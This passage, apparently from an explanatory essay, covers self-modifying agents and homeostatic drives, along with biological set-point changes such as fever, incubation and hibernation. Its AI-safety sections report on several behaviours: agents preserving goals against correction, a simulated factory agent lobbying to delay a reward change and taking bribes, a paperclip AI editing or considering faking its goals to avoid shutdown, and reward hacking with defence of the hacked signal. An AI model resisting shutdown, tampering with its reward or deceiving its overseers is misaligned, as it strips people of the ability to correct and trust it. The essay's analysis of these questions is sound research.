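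The shifted set point also discourages recovery. The drive function penalizes an excess as much as a shortage, so with the set point at 40, a meal that raises glucose from 40 to 60 earns −20. The animal would eat to get back to 40 but avoid the food it needs to reach 100. If the drive were deleted, the same meal would earn 0, and another motive could still lead the animal to eat it.

Taste could be such a motive. In Keramati and Gutkin's account of overeating, an animal gets a bonus, T, for eating very palatable food, whether or not it needs the food. They show that when the drive is the squared distance from the set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the food's nutritional content. A bonus of 400 on a 20-unit meal would raise it by 10 units. An animal that had deleted its hunger might therefore survive on food it liked, but how much it ate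 would not depend on what its body needed.

One of their simulations suggests what the body would lose if an agent deleted its drive. They started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and had each move one unit up or down at each of 1,500 steps. The agents learned to avoid moves that increased the drive, and none ever got more than 61 units from the set point. Without the drive, every move would earn the same reward, so the agents would move at random and more than a fifth would finish over 61 units away.

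Some of this damage may be hard to reverse. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which builds on the same model, describes a vulnerable body as one whose internal state affects the agent's ability to regulate that state. An animal that deleted its hunger and restored it much later might be too weak to find food.

Deleting one drive also changes the value of satisfying the others. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n > m > 1, which makes a drink less rewarding to an animal that is also very hungry. With n = 4 and m = 2, suppose the animal is 3 units short of food and 2 units short of water. A drink that halves the water shortage gives a reward of about 0.8, but after the animal deletes its hunger, the same drink gives 3. An animal that judged the edit only by the reward from drinking would therefore favour it.

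The drive function might also become distorted without a deliberate edit. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of later work on the model, mentions research linking such distortions to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that often accompanies depression.

### When the agent itself can end

An agent could also end its drives by ceasing to exist. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that its choice depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and acts to maximise its expected reward. Some programs AIXI uses as hypotheses may stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1.

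Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent estimates a one in ten chance of dying at that step. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though nobody assigned death a reward.

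A version of the agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative (Theorem 7), but takes such an action whenever one is available if its rewards are always negative (Theorem 8). Both proofs use the fact that certain death is worth 0 whatever the reward range, which makes it worse than any future with a positive total reward and better than any future with a negative one. Shifting the rewards from a 0-to-1 range to a −1-to-0 range therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

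This closely resembles the forager's case, but erasing a drive leaves the rest of the agent running. Suppose an agent has a hunger worth −4 and a curiosity worth 3. Living with both is worth −1 and death is worth 0, so it would choose death if those were its only options. If it could erase only its hunger, it would expect a value of 3 and have a reason to stay alive.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard. A designer could build an agent whose negative rewards would lead it to end itself once it was capable enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that it would be difficult to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. A designer could also remove the effect by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

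An agent that has to learn about its environment also tends to underestimate the danger, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking two worlds equally likely, a safe one and one with a one-in-ten chance of death at each step. After surviving ten steps, it favours the safe world by nearly 3 to 1. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated risk of death on the path it actually takes falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

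In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability has to mean death. They argue that it could equally represent ignorance about what happens next, and they examine an agent that fills the gap with the worst possible rewards. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has a one in two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. If the agent counts everything after the end as 0, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it instead assumes it would keep getting the lowest reward in this environment, which is 1, always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice.

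Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the choices of an agent that assumes the worst in this way, because the worst case falls by the same amount. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism. The attraction to death in Theorem 8 therefore depends on how the mathematics is interpreted as well as on the sign of the rewards.

### Is removing a desire as good as satisfying it?

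Philosophers face a similar question about zero when they ask what makes a life go well. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses theories on which a person's life goes better the more fully their desires are satisfied. Summative versions of these theories assess each desire separately and add up the results.

Parfit's counterexample is an addiction whose cravings are always met. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unmet for an hour, and the supply is free and never runs out. The injections are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If each satisfied craving adds 1 to the value of your life, the addiction adds 365 a year, and curing you would be a loss. Parfit finds it hard to believe that the addiction would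 benefit you.

Under a summative theory of this kind, an agent gains by acquiring desires that are easy to satisfy, much as the forager gains by inflating its signal on the 0-to-1 scale. Hemmerich (2023) argues in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that desire theories need a principle for combining desires, and that trivially satisfied desires are a problem for such theories. A desire that two and two make four can never be frustrated, much as a utility function that always returns 1 can never give a low score.

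Parfit answers by counting only global preferences, which concern a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would probably prefer a life without the addiction, however many cravings it let you satisfy. The main objection is that many creatures have desires but no global preferences. A rat can want food without having any view of its life as a whole, so global preferences can't easily explain what makes the rat's life go well.

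Global preferences can also be edited. If the drug made you prefer the life of an addict, the addiction would pass the test when judged by your new preferences. Your present preferences would still reject it, but Parfit argues against using a person's actual preferences to decide how well things would go for them in other circumstances, as Heathwood (2020) notes in his commentary.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is only as good as not having the preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Satisfied cravings then add nothing, so Parfit's addict gains nothing from the injections and loses nothing by being cured. This puts the zero at full satisfaction, as on the −1-to-0 scale, where having a drive is at best as good as not having it.

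The main objection to antifrustrationism is what it implies about good lives. If a person satisfies 999 of their thousand desires and fails to satisfy a minor one, the satisfied desires count for 0 and the frustrated one counts against the life. By this measure, it would have been better for the person never to have existed. Most people find that much harder to accept than what the theory implies about the addict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with reducing suffering, names Arrhenius, Ryberg, Danielsson and Holtug as the most interesting of Fehige's critics.

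Neither theory shows that a starving animal would be as well off deleting its hunger as eating. Fehige's comparison assumes that other things are equal, and they rarely are when an animal deletes its hunger instead of eating. If the animal also wants to live, play or raise its young, starvation will frustrate those desires even though it no longer wants food.

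## Why would an agent protect its goals, and where does that argument fail?

An agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal, because a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. This is the main reason to expect a self-modifying agent to act on a drive such as hunger instead of deleting it. The argument doesn't cover agents that value only their reward signal. Even an agent it does cover may change its goal if someone offers it enough in return, or lose the goal through small errors in choosing its successors.

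### The argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would want to preserve its utility function. If a book-loving agent somehow acquired the goal of burning books, it would stop serving its original goal and start working against it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the same idea goal-content integrity. He distinguished final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it values as means, and argued that keeping one's final goals is a useful means to almost any of them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

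1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. It ranks its options by how well they serve the goal it has now.
3. It foresees that a change of goal would change its later actions.
4. Those later actions would serve its present goal less well.
5. It therefore has a reason to avoid the change and to stop others from making it.

The theorem about realistic agents is a formal version of this argument. The argument gives an agent a reason to protect its goals, but other reasons can outweigh it. It also applies only to final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns. A forager that values full energy stores for their own sake would therefore protect that goal, but one that values survival and uses hunger only as a means to survive would turn its hunger down whenever it led to overeating.

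For software, Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as another copy keeps pursuing the same goal.

Omohundro calls tendencies such as goal protection "drives", but Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests a psychological tug like hunger. He points out that people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, without having a drive to file them. Goal protection likewise results from planning, so an agent that doesn't plan won't tend to protect its goal unless something else produces that tendency.

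### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that means-end rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. They argue that an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has that goal, so it cannot be failing to pursue it.

In one version of their example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints all day, doesn't press the button and leaves the wall half finished the next morning. She worked towards her goal for as long as she had it, so Southan and colleagues conclude that she was not irrational at any point.

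A critic of the paper replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping that goal is one of the means she needs. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answer that she fails only later, when the goal is no longer hers. But an agent can be irrational before it fails, just as someone who throws away their only paintbrush is irrational before the deadline passes.

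The critic's reply seems right for any agent that ranks its plans by its present goal. If a finished wall scores 1 and an unfinished one scores 0, pressing the button is the better plan. Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent can abandon its goals without being irrational, and they don't predict that agents will. So predicting that a particular agent will keep its goals requires knowing how it evaluates the future.

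### Goal preservation in a simulated factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent of the kind the argument describes. The agent runs a car factory in a toy world that it models perfectly, and it receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2.

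The basic agent diverts some production into lobbying people to delay pressing the button. Holtman removes this incentive with a correction term that compensates the agent for the reward it loses when people press the button. He then lets the corrected agent edit its own reward function at the third step.

One edit changed the reward for electric cars before the button press. When the new reward was 0.5, 1 or 1.5, the agent was indifferent, because petrol cars still earned a higher reward and its successor would build the same cars. When the new reward was 2, 2.5 or 3, it always declined the edit. At exactly 2, the successor would have no preference between the two kinds of car, and the simulator scores a tie by its worst outcome. The agent therefore protected its future behaviour rather than the exact formula, as the theorem predicts.

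Holtman also added a magical cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it gives up its correction term. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, and then went back to lobbying. In some runs it foresaw the bribe and began lobbying before the cat arrived, so that its successor would be in a better position as judged by the goals it held before the bribe.

A designer could try to prevent this by making the agent dislike edits. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent held out until the cat offered 5,006 cars. Each car earned a reward of 2, so the penalty only raised the required offer by 5,000 cars. In a more complex world, such a large penalty might also lead the agent to devote many resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, and anyone who threatened to alter the function could extort cars from it, even if the threat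 wasn't very credible. Omohundro adds that an agent averse to changing itself could build a second agent to do the work instead.

These simulations show what the premises imply for a perfect planner. They aren't evidence that agents produced by training satisfy the premises.

### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed almost the opposite view. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*, is that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its reward function. It is a joke and has no proof, but the argument behind it is that an AI acts to get as much reward as possible, and a superintelligent one could alter whatever calculates its reward. That would give it the maximum reward, so it would have no reason to do anything more difficult.

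The argument doesn't need the appeal to difficulty, which is misleading because a machine has no reason to save effort unless effort lowers its reward. A forager that can hold its signal at 1 scores higher on that signal than one that earns 0.6 a step by foraging, even if the hack is difficult.

The usual reply is that the theorem does not distinguish agents that value a reward signal from agents that value states of the world. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is the number in the register, it can stop playing and increase that number directly, but if its utility function is the number of games it actually wins, changing the register gains it nothing.

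*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes the first robot as an agent whose designers were mistaken about its goal. On this account, the robot wanted a high number all along and winning at chess was only a means to it, so its final goal hasn't changed.

This reply defeats the theorem as a claim about every superintelligent AI, but it doesn't explain how to build an agent that cares about the world. Defenders of the theorem argue that a designer who could make a robot care about real wins could also make it care about winning without harming anyone, so the reply makes safe goals seem suspiciously easy to specify. Critics answer that designers have many chances to get a goal wrong and that a single mistake could be catastrophic. Training might also produce an agent that values something that happened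 to accompany its reward and its intended goal, rather than either of them.

An agent that does value its reward signal would hack it if it knew about the hack and could carry it out. Like the hedonistic forager, it would have a reason to guard the hacked signal against repair or shutdown, and perhaps to gather resources to defend it.

The agent would have no reason to avoid this trouble by editing its own forecasts to show a 100% chance of survival. It would evaluate that edit using its current forecasts, which would show that false confidence does nothing to prevent a shutdown. An agent can therefore find it worthwhile to fake its reward but not its expectations. It might still neglect its defences if it cared only about the next few moments, because the threat would be too far off to matter.

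### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

David Manheim suggested that a reward function that is easy to hack could be a mild safeguard. A system may become clever enough to tamper with its reward during the long development that precedes superintelligence. If it tampers, it gains nothing from becoming cleverer, and its development stalls.

Research that makes tampering harder could remove this safeguard, and the system would then keep improving until it could find exploits its designers hadn't foreseen. Manheim inferred that moderate progress in AI safety might be more dangerous than very little progress, though he called this the most speculative part of his argument.

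The valve is useful only if the system is harmless after the hack, and a system that defends its signal isn't harmless. If the system doesn't defend its signal, its developers will probably shut it down and try a design that is harder to hack. They want systems that do their jobs, so they have a commercial reason to block the easy hacks even without help from safety researchers. The valve might therefore delay a dangerous system, but it's unlikely to prevent one.

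### When the present goal favours a new one

Bostrom lists four reasons why an agent might intentionally change its final goals. It might want to make a particular impression on others, or to satisfy or frustrate their preferences about its goals. It might also have a final goal about its own goals. Finally, storing part of its utility function might take more resources than that part is worth.

An agent could delete a drive to free the memory it takes up. If a machine always kept a forager's stores full, the forager's hunger would almost never affect what happened. A foresighted forager might then delete the hunger, provided that the extra memory was worth more than the small risk of the machine breaking down.

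Miller and colleagues argue that a rational agent should change its goal if and only if it expects the change to serve its current goal better. They concentrate on changes that affect how others treat the agent. Changing its goal can help the agent even when changing its behavior alone would not, they argue, because others may respond to the goal itself. For example, a villain with a brain scanner might threaten to destroy everything you value unless you start valuing something else, and outward obedience wouldn't satisfy him.

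In their main example, an AI cares only about making paperclips, and its programmers are thinking of turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. Suppose the unchanged AI has a 10% chance of surviving to make a million paperclips, while the changed one is certain to survive and make half a million. The original goal then favors the change, which yields 500,000 paperclips instead of an expected 100,000.

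The AI would do even better if it could fake the change, but in the story it decides that the programmers would be too likely to catch it. Goal changes of this kind therefore only make sense if others can at least partly observe the agent's goals.

An agent could even change its goals so that its enemies' attempts to hurt it serve its original goals. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents might publicly acquire an intense dislike of green paperclips. The hostile agents would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these would count as much as any others towards its original goal.

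*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, describes more ordinary bargains. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its original goals than be destroyed.

An agent might also edit itself to resist blackmail. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could make itself a poor target by publicly acquiring a strong aversion to giving in. If a captor withheld food to control a forager, the forager could remove the captor's leverage by deleting its hunger. Judged by the forager's present goal, though, the deletion would be worthwhile only if it left the forager's stores fuller, and the captor might let the forager starve instead.

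A series of bargains can also turn an agent against its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each changing its goal to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then unexpectedly meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the thumbtacks gained by cooperating outweigh the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change served the goal it had at the time.

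The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by making its first change only on the condition that it would never accept a later one that conflicted with its original goal. But a partner may trust an agent less if an old goal still partly binds it.

### Goals about the agent's own state

An agent can also have a goal that it achieves directly by changing its own goals. Omohundro's example is an agent whose utility is the length of time that its stored utility function has the value zero, so the best way to maximise its utility is to overwrite that function with zero. Omohundro considers this an obscure design that nobody would be likely to want. In Bostrom's more familiar example, an agent might have a final goal of becoming the type of agent that is motivated by compassion.

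Whether a hungry agent has reason to delete its hunger depends on what exactly it wants. Deletion is a bad plan for an agent that wants full energy stores, but it completely achieves the goal of an agent that wants not to feel hungry, and foresight only makes that agent's choice clearer. Both agents would eat in ordinary circumstances, so an observer might not be able to tell them apart until the agents could modify their own drives.

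### When one drive can silence another

In the argument for goal preservation, the agent judges edits by a single standard. An agent with several drives might combine them into one standard, but one drive might instead gain control of the edit.

Suppose a forager divides ten hours a day between finding food, which satisfies its hunger, and exploring, which satisfies its curiosity. Each drive's score is the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split scores √5, or about 2.24, on each drive, for a total of 4.47. If the forager deletes its curiosity, it spends all ten hours finding food and scores √10, or about 3.16, on hunger. The edit raises the hunger score by 0.93 but lowers the combined score for both original drives by 1.31.

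If curiosity controls the edit, the same calculation favours deleting hunger, at least until the forager is too weak to explore. An agent can therefore lose a drive that the agent as a whole would be better off keeping.

A truce may be better for both drives than a fight for control. If each had an even chance of permanently silencing the other, fighting would be worth about 1.58 to each, compared with 2.24 from sharing. Judged by hunger alone, fighting would be better than sharing only if hunger had more than a 71% chance of winning. The agent is therefore most likely to lose a drive when another drive has much better access to the controls.

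### Why small mistakes can grow

An agent with a single goal can still lose it by making mistakes. The exponential losses that Tětek and colleagues found for slightly imperfect optimisers follow from a short calculation. Suppose that by step t, the agent's edits have led to a policy that loses an amount δ of the value still available. Discounted back to the first step, the loss is γ^(t−1) × δ. If the agent accepts any plan whose loss from the first step is at most ε, then

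γ^(t−1) × δ ≤ ε, so δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the largest acceptable loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.29 at step 11 and 2.4 at step 31. By step 45 it has reached 10, the most value an agent could have.

This growth doesn't appear with a perfectly rational agent because its ε is 0, and 0 divided by γ^(t−1) is 0 at every step. Any positive ε, however small, eventually reaches the ceiling. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 only delays the possible total loss from step 45 to step 89.

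Tětek and colleagues show that losses this large can occur by constructing a chain of policies with good actions up to some distant step and bad ones from then on, like the forager's plan to delete its hunger 38 steps later. Steeper discounting makes the loss happen sooner. With γ = 0.5 and the same ε of 0.1, an agent could lose everything by the sixth step.

The disaster can also be unlikely instead of distant. Adapting another of their examples, suppose the forager has a one in fifty chance of seeing a particular bird at the next step. It could install a policy that deletes its hunger if it sees the bird. Deletion would reduce its value by 5, but the expected loss is 0.9 × 5/50 = 0.09, which is within its tolerance of 0.1.

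The agent never gives up more than ε by its own discounted measure. The result matters to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does, for example because they gave it a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable. Telling the agent about its imprecision might not help, since it would reason about that information just as imprecisely.

### Do advanced agents have fixed goals?

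The argument explains why an agent would keep a fixed final goal, but not why it would have one. Critics point to humans, who became far more capable than other apes without acquiring a single permanent goal. People often change their goals, sometimes on purpose. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake.

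One reply is that changeable goals tend to become stable in an agent that can edit itself. For example, a person might want to drink every evening but want to be sober every morning. At each time, they would like to remove the desire they have at the other. They would always prefer a permanent goal, though not always the same one, so an agent with enough control over itself might eventually fix one of the two goals or a compromise. This assumes that each temporary goal extends beyond the time when the agent has it, but someone who wants a drink tonight may not care what they want next week.

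Human experience is weak evidence on either side. People can't rewrite their goals directly, so the fact that they haven't doesn't show that they wouldn't if they could.

Another reply is that agents with shifting goals could still be dangerous, because resources and survival are useful for most goals. Even if that's true, it doesn't show that these agents would protect any particular goal.

An agent might also welcome a new value when its existing ones give it little guidance. A person who wants to be kind and honest may be unable to choose a charity based on those values alone, and may adopt a broader moral principle to decide. If the principle fits their existing values, they have changed their goals in a way those values support. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that superintelligent agents could reflect on their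 final goals and would sometimes do so, although it is unclear how often.

Designers could also build an agent that treats its utility function as an estimate of what people want. When it revised the estimate, it would be correcting a belief, and its final goal of doing what people want would stay the same. Such an agent might readily delete a hunger its designers had given it by mistake, because it never valued the hunger for its own sake.

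## How and why do organisms change their own set points?

Organisms change their set points when keeping the old ones would interfere with survival or breeding. A sick animal warms itself above its normal temperature, a hibernating squirrel cools almost to freezing, and a hen sitting on eggs loses weight even with food within reach. Mrosovsky (1990), in *Rheostasis*, used that term for changes in which the body still corrects departures from a target, but the target itself moves.

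Inherited mechanisms make these changes in response to an infection, the time of year or a clutch of eggs, and the animal doesn't weigh them up first, unlike the hungry forager.

### Fever

During a fever, the brain raises the body's temperature target. If the target rises from 37 to 39 degrees, a person at 37 is 2 degrees below it. They shiver, curl up and look for blankets, although they are no colder than before. When the target drops back to 37 after they have warmed to 39, they are 2 degrees too hot and start to sweat. *New Insights into the Role of Glutathione in the Mechanism of Fever* describes both phases. The chills are good evidence that the target has moved, because a person who was only failing to lose heat would try to cool down.

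Fish and reptiles produce little heat of their own, so they run a fever by moving somewhere warmer. *Conserved Fever Pathways across Vertebrates* defines this behavioural fever as a rise in the temperature the animal prefers. Infected honeybees heat the whole hive.

Raising the body's temperature set point to produce a fever takes a lot of energy. *Thermal Restriction as an Antimicrobial Function of Fever* (Casadevall, 2016) reports that keeping a mammal's body 2 degrees warmer can raise its metabolism by 20%. *Fever integrates antimicrobial defences, inflammation control, and tissue repair* adds that fever increases the risk from predators and lowers reproductive success. It infers that the benefits outweigh these harms because fever has survived over 550 million years of animal evolution.

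More direct evidence comes from *Behavioural fever is a synergic signal amplifying the innate immune response*, in which zebrafish with behavioural fever sharply increased the activity of their antiviral genes and rapidly cleared viral infection. One fish herpesvirus makes decoy receptors that delay the fever and let the virus multiply more, which suggests that the fever harms the virus.

### A lowered target or an overridden drive?

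Incubation in birds looks more like deleting a drive than fever does, because it reduces what the animal does instead of adding to it. A junglefowl hen, a close wild relative of the domestic chicken, eats little while she sits on her eggs, and her weight falls by about 10%. She loses weight even when food is within reach of the nest, which counts against biologists' earlier explanation that the strain of nesting caused the loss. Either her target weight has dropped, so she isn't hungry, or she is hungry but her urge to sit is stronger.

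Sherry, Mrosovsky and Hogan tested this in 1980 by taking away incubating hens' food for six days and then returning it. If the hens' target weight hadn't changed, they should have kept gaining until they neared their old weight. Mrosovsky reports that they ate more than usual but returned only to the weight of undisturbed hens at the same stage of incubation. The result was similar early and late in incubation, so the target seems to fall gradually over the weeks.

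The hens also defended the lower target. After two or three days without food, they left the eggs more often and for longer, probably to look for food. If the fast went on too long, they abandoned the nest. Mrosovsky considers this reasonable, since a time without food is a bad time to raise chicks.

Other animals pass the same test. The Svalbard ptarmigan, a grouse of the high Arctic, fattens in autumn and loses weight through the winter, even when caged with plenty of food. After a week's fast in December, captive birds ate until they returned to the normal weight for the time of year. Siberian hamsters lose up to 40% of their weight over 12 to 14 weeks of short days. *An appetite for growth* reports that underfed hamsters, once their food is restored, return only to the weight appropriate to the time they have spent in short days.

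In an experiment on hoarding, rats carried more food home the further they were below their usual weight, and the weight at which they stopped gave an estimate of their set point. Female rats in heat stopped hoarding at a lower weight, so their set point had dropped. The gain, which is how much hoarding each gram of lost weight adds, was about the same as at other times.

Brain measurements complicate this account for hens. Dunn, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Hypothalamic Agouti‐Related Peptide mRNA is Elevated During Natural and Stress‐Induced Anorexia*, studied agouti-related peptide (AgRP), which promotes eating and is made by certain neurons in the hypothalamus. When the hens incubated eggs, they cut their food intake from about 100 grams a day to 20. After three weeks they weighed 1,127 grams on average, against 1,431 for laying hens, and only about 40 grams of the difference came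 from their shrunken reproductive organs.

Dunn and colleagues expected incubating hens to show no extra hunger signal if their target weight had dropped. Instead, the AgRP gene, which promotes hunger, was about five times as active as in laying hens. In a second experiment, it was about as active in incubating hens as in hens restricted to the same small ration. This suggests that the brain still responds to the lost weight and that something else suppresses eating.

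The two findings are compatible, because a steady brake on eating has the same effect as a lower target. Write r for the old target, w for the hen's weight, G for the gain and I for the strength of the brake. Then

urge to eat = G × (r − w) − I = G × [(r − I/G) − w]

The brake lowers the weight at which the hen stops regaining weight from r to r − I/G. Suppose the old target is 830 grams, the gain is 1 and the brake is 80. At 750 grams, hunger and brake cancel. A hen starved to 700 grams has a hunger of 130, which exceeds the brake by 50, so she eats until she is back at 750. A refed hen would also stop at 750 grams if the target itself had moved there, but her hunger signal at that weight would be 0 instead of 80. For the target to appear to fall gradually, the brake has to strengthen as incubation goes on.

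The refeeding test therefore rules out the idea that the urge to sit blocks eating no matter how thin the hen gets, but it can't show that the brain stores a new target. The AgRP result tentatively favours a brake on eating, though Dunn and colleagues measured gene activity rather than the peptide's effect, and two other appetite genes didn't change. They suggest that an intact hunger signal helps the hen because she may need to feed vigorously when she leaves the nest, or abandon the eggs if her reserves run too low.

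### Hibernation

Hibernating animals lower both their body temperature and their appetite. *Hypothalamic hormone deficiency enables physiological anorexia in ground squirrels during hibernation* (Mohr, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2024) describes ground squirrels that hibernate for five to seven months at a body temperature of 2 to 4 °C, warming up for about a day every two or three weeks.

A mammal that cools below 37 degrees normally narrows the blood vessels in its skin to save heat. Wood (2025), in *Perspective*, points out that torpor, a cold, inactive state, couldn't occur if this system kept its usual target temperature. The brain still controls temperature during torpor, but within very different limits.

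Appetite stays low even when the squirrels are warm and awake. When offered food in this state, they ate 2.4 grams a day, compared with 14 grams in summer, although they had lost about half their weight by the end of the season. Mohr and colleagues injected them with ghrelin, a hormone the stomach releases during fasting. In summer, the injection raised food intake over two hours from 0.3 to 2.3 grams. In hibernation, intake went from 0.2 to 0.4 grams, a difference that could be due to chance. Hibernating squirrels ate more when the researchers infused thyroid hormone into the hypothalamus, so the feeding circuit still worked but lacked a hormone.

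The squirrel's brain seems to use a different method from the hen's. In the hen, the hunger gene is very active but something opposes it. In the squirrel, the AgRP peptide builds up inside the neurons, which suggests that they release less of it and respond weakly to signs of an empty stomach. This is more like a thermostat with a biased sensor than one with a new setting, though both can produce the same behaviour. Wood suspects that tanycytes, cells that line a fluid-filled cavity beside the hypothalamus, shift the target by changing their sensitivity to signals about the body's fuel. She describes this as an untested hypothesis and says nobody yet knows how a body alters its set points.

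Both edits seem to benefit the animal. A squirrel that left its burrow to search for food in winter would risk meeting a predator. Mrosovsky adds that eating shortens the bouts of torpor that save energy. Without a lower set point, the hibernator would grow hungrier as it lost weight, and its hunger would drive it to eat and so lose the energy savings.

Mice don't hibernate, but they have similar controls. *Thermal challenge and food intake* describes neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that can trigger a similar state. When researchers activate them, the mouse becomes cold, still and uninterested in food, with no evident tissue damage. In *Circadian rhythms remain temperature compensated during a Q neuron–induced hibernation-like state*, Hirano, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) used these neurons to keep mice near 25 degrees for extended periods.

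### Does body weight have a set point?

Some researchers doubt that body weight has a set point, at least in humans. If it doesn't, weight can change without the body having changed a set point.

A body can hold a steady weight without a target because a heavier body burns more energy. Suppose a person eats 2,500 kilocalories a day and burns 1,000 plus 20 for every kilogram of body weight. Their weight is stable at 75 kilograms. If they diet down to 70 kilograms and then return to their old meals, they burn 2,400 a day, 100 less than they eat, and drift back towards 75. If they eat 2,700 a day instead, they settle at 85 kilograms. Speakman and Hall (2023) call this the dynamic equilibrium model. Under this model, fat only appears to be regulated around a reference point.

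The settling point model lies between this and a fixed target. In this model, the body resists a change in weight, but too weakly to undo it, so weight settles at a new level. Geary (2018), in *Ingestive Classics*, traces the idea to a 1977 thought experiment by David Wirtshafter and John Davis, who tried to explain weight control using negative feedback without a set point. A third proposal, the dual-intervention point model, has an upper and a lower limit. Weight drifts with the environment between these limits, and the body pushes back only when weight moves outside them.

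Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani (2025), in *Body weight regulation models in humans*, find a lack of experiments that can distinguish between models of weight regulation. Most adults keep their weight within 5%, but this doesn't require any feedback on eating. People overeat after being underfed, which is better evidence of active regulation. A fixed-target model predicts this response at any starting weight, whereas the two-limit model predicts it only once a person has crossed a limit. Researchers also don't know which quantity the body would be regulating, since fat, lean tissue and stored carbohydrate are all candidates. In January 2026, Pennington Biomedical, where some of this work took place, was still calling for further studies.

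The seasonal animals are harder to explain as a passive balance, because after a fast they eat more than usual and then stop at a weight that depends on the date. But their behaviour can't prove that a target exists as a separate part of the brain. The thermostat's rule, output = G × (r − p), can be rewritten as output = G × r − G × p, a fixed push minus a response to the sensor. A body could follow the second rule without storing r anywhere, and "changing the set point" would then mean changing the size of the push.

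### Regulation ahead of need

Feedback corrects an error after it appears, but animals often act earlier. Rats do most of their mealtime drinking before the meal or in its first 30 seconds, too soon for the food to have dehydrated them. In another experiment that Mrosovsky cites, doves deprived of water for 48 hours drank more in a warm room than in a cool one, before they could have lost much water to the heat.

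Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term allostasis in 1988 for regulation that changes the body's targets to suit expected demands. *On the value of seasonal mammals for identifying mechanisms* (Ebling, 2014) gives clear examples of mammals adjusting their appetite and metabolism before hibernation, migration or milk production. A squirrel that fattens in late summer has no shortage to correct. Its current error signal can't show that it will need a higher target, so the forecast must come from another source, such as an inherited response to day length.

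A forecasting system can also move a target in a harmful direction. In a possible example, Ahmed and Koob (1998) let rats press a lever for intravenous cocaine for either one or six hours a day. The one-hour rats kept their intake low and steady, while the six-hour rats took more and more over the following days. Afterwards the six-hour rats also took more cocaine across a range of doses, and after a month without the drug their intake climbed again, to a higher level than before. Ahmed and Koob proposed that long access had raised the rats' "hedonic set point", the level of drug reward they were trying to reach.

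A higher target for cocaine strengthens the rat's drive without improving its health. But the experiment measured how much cocaine the rats took, and intake would also rise if their reward system had become less responsive, so that the same dose left them further from an unchanged target. Later allostatic theories of addiction emphasise this loss of responsiveness. Researchers still dispute how it leads to compulsive use.

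### Losing a drive altogether

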